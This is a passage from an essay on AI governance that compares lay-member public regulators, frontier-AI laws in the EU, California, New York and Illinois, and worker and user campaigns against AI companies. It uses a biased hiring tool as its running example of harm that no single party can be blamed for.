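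In the chapter *Putting the Public into the Public Body*, she proposes changing whose interests count inside the regulator by centring public bodies on lay members, who are neither industry insiders nor technical specialists. These bodies would have regulatory powers, recommend policies, and speculate about how a technology might change society before anyone could prove harm.

Browne draws on two existing institutions. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and by law most of its members come from outside those fields. The Irish Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 citizens, chosen to resemble the population, to hear evidence on abortion and other questions. It recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban in a 2018 referendum. Unlike the assembly, which could only make recommendations,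 the fertility regulator has real powers, but Browne thinks its remit is limited to liability.

The kind of body she proposes could investigate hiring tools without accusing anyone. It could ask what happens to people whom every employer rejects, and order vendors to supply the data. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients had no such power over the welfare algorithm it opposed.

The lay members would still depend on experts for their facts, and companies would presumably lobby them. The political scientist Anthony Bertelli, in a comment on Browne's book, welcomes its case for regulators that are independent of politics. But a regulator that voters can't influence has some of the uncontrolled power that republicans object to. Choosing members by lot for short terms would reduce this problem but not remove it.

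A harder objection is that if nobody can trace a harm to its causes, the body may not be able to tell whether its remedy worked. Browne can reply that the body could measure results without tracing each cause. If people with career gaps found work sooner after a new rule, and those in places without the rule did not, that would be reasonable evidence that the rule worked.

Georgetown Law's *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* (2025) recommends that American agencies include the public at every stage, from choosing what to regulate to enforcing the rules. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) suggests that users help write the rules for how AI behaves. A company could adopt Siu's idea right away, but it could also ignore what users said unless it gave up some control.

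### Laws that look for fault and laws that monitor

Browne's *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* treats the EU AI Act as an attempt to find or deter those directly responsible for harm, which she considers vital but not enough. Buddeberg, by contrast, says that European rules rely on regulation as well as liability. Both are partly right, because the Act contains rules for finding a party at fault and rules for monitoring a system. A regulator has to show that a company broke a rule before fining it, but a duty to publish a safety plan applies even to companies that have done nothing wrong.

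California's SB 53 is mostly a monitoring law. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. They must also summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they find in their own use of these models. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025).

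New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

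Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). In 2022, the Commission also proposed a directive on liability for harm from AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would both put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The act is still a discussion draft.

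None of the three state laws would apply to the hiring tool, because its vendor doesn't build frontier models. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude it, because it covers only risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If the career-gap penalty kept 50,000 women out of work for an extra year, at a loss of $30,000 each, they would lose $1.5 billion in total, but the loss wouldn't count because it didn't come from a single incident.

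The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, but European lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the duties for such systems until December 2027. Even then, vendors and employers will answer only for their own systems, and nobody will have to check what happens to an applicant whom many systems reject. These laws also include no way to measure a gradual loss of human influence. A city that depended on its software too heavily to overrule it might still comply with all of them. The cost of childcare, which explains many career gaps, is outside the scope of AI law and would be better addressed by other policies.

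Monitoring also helps less if the public can't see the results. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports and risk assessments from public records requests. There may be good security reasons for this, but it leaves out the citizens whom Young expected to put pressure on governments.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit comparing how people of different sexes and races fare. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Employers have a lot of room to decide whether the rules cover their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

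### What workers and users have achieved

Buddeberg relies on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study of AI labour by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant. They write that workers can put pressure on companies by blocking the flow of work or by sounding the alarm. The Kenyans who reported what Meta's smart glasses had recorded did the latter. Investigations followed, but so did mass layoffs. In April 2025, content moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance in Nairobi, which could make it harder for a client to escape one union by moving the work elsewhere. Unions also helped negotiate the 2026 convention on platform work, which is probably the largest gain so far, at least in countries that ratify it.

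Better-paid workers have protested too. In 2025, Microsoft employees campaigned against the company's sales to the Israeli military, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. That September, the company cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper's evidence may well have mattered more than the protests, though the employees had raised the issue first.

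In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies not to let the American military use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight. OpenAI signed a contract with the military anyway. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and within days the company added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It is hard to say how much the letter, the cancellations or the bad publicity contributed to that change.

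Most of these campaigns changed a particular contract, at best, and left the industry much as it was. One reason is that Young's guides point to different people. Moderators have a strong interest in change, but a client can replace them easily. Leading AI engineers are much harder to replace, but many have high salaries and shares in the company. An alliance between the two groups would have more power than either has now.

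Users are in a weaker position than the students who campaigned against sweatshops. As Buddeberg points out, people in rich countries can do without another cheap shirt, but AI has become very hard to avoid. Lisa can't boycott a hiring tool that employers choose. She could stop applying to companies that use it, but that would hurt her more than the vendor.

### "Everyone is responsible"

A company that wants to avoid lawsuits might welcome a theory in which everyone shares responsibility. The vendor could call bias a problem for the whole of society and sponsor a conference on it without removing the penalty. Buddeberg suspects that even some technology companies' calls for regulation are motivated more by profit than by morality.

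The standard reply is that shared responsibility adds to liability rather than replacing it. Young said so herself, and Apel thought that his co-responsibility "by no means excludes" the ordinary kind. Mantouvalou takes the same view of governments in *Structural Injustice and Workers' Rights*. According to a review, she wants human rights law to hold the state responsible for unjust structures it has helped to maintain, while unions and civil society groups take up the political responsibility that Young described. Browne also defends liability where a court can establish it, but says it "ought not to set the limits of our political ambitions".

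This is logically right, because responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among people. Larry still has reason to support better childcare even if a court orders the vendor to compensate the women it wrongly screened out, and his joining a campaign doesn't reduce what the vendor owes them.

But money and attention are limited. A regulator with ten investigators can't pursue every vendor and also study the labour market, and a newspaper that blames "society" may not name the vendor. The Commission's withdrawn directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and a rejected applicant like Lisa would badly need that evidence. Its withdrawal shows that companies can escape new liability even while people keep talking about responsible AI.

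One way to judge a company that talks about shared responsibility is by whether it gives others what they need to do their share. The vendor could publish its results for men and women separately, let outside researchers test the model, and promise not to punish engineers who report problems. Each step would also make it easier for people to sue the vendor.
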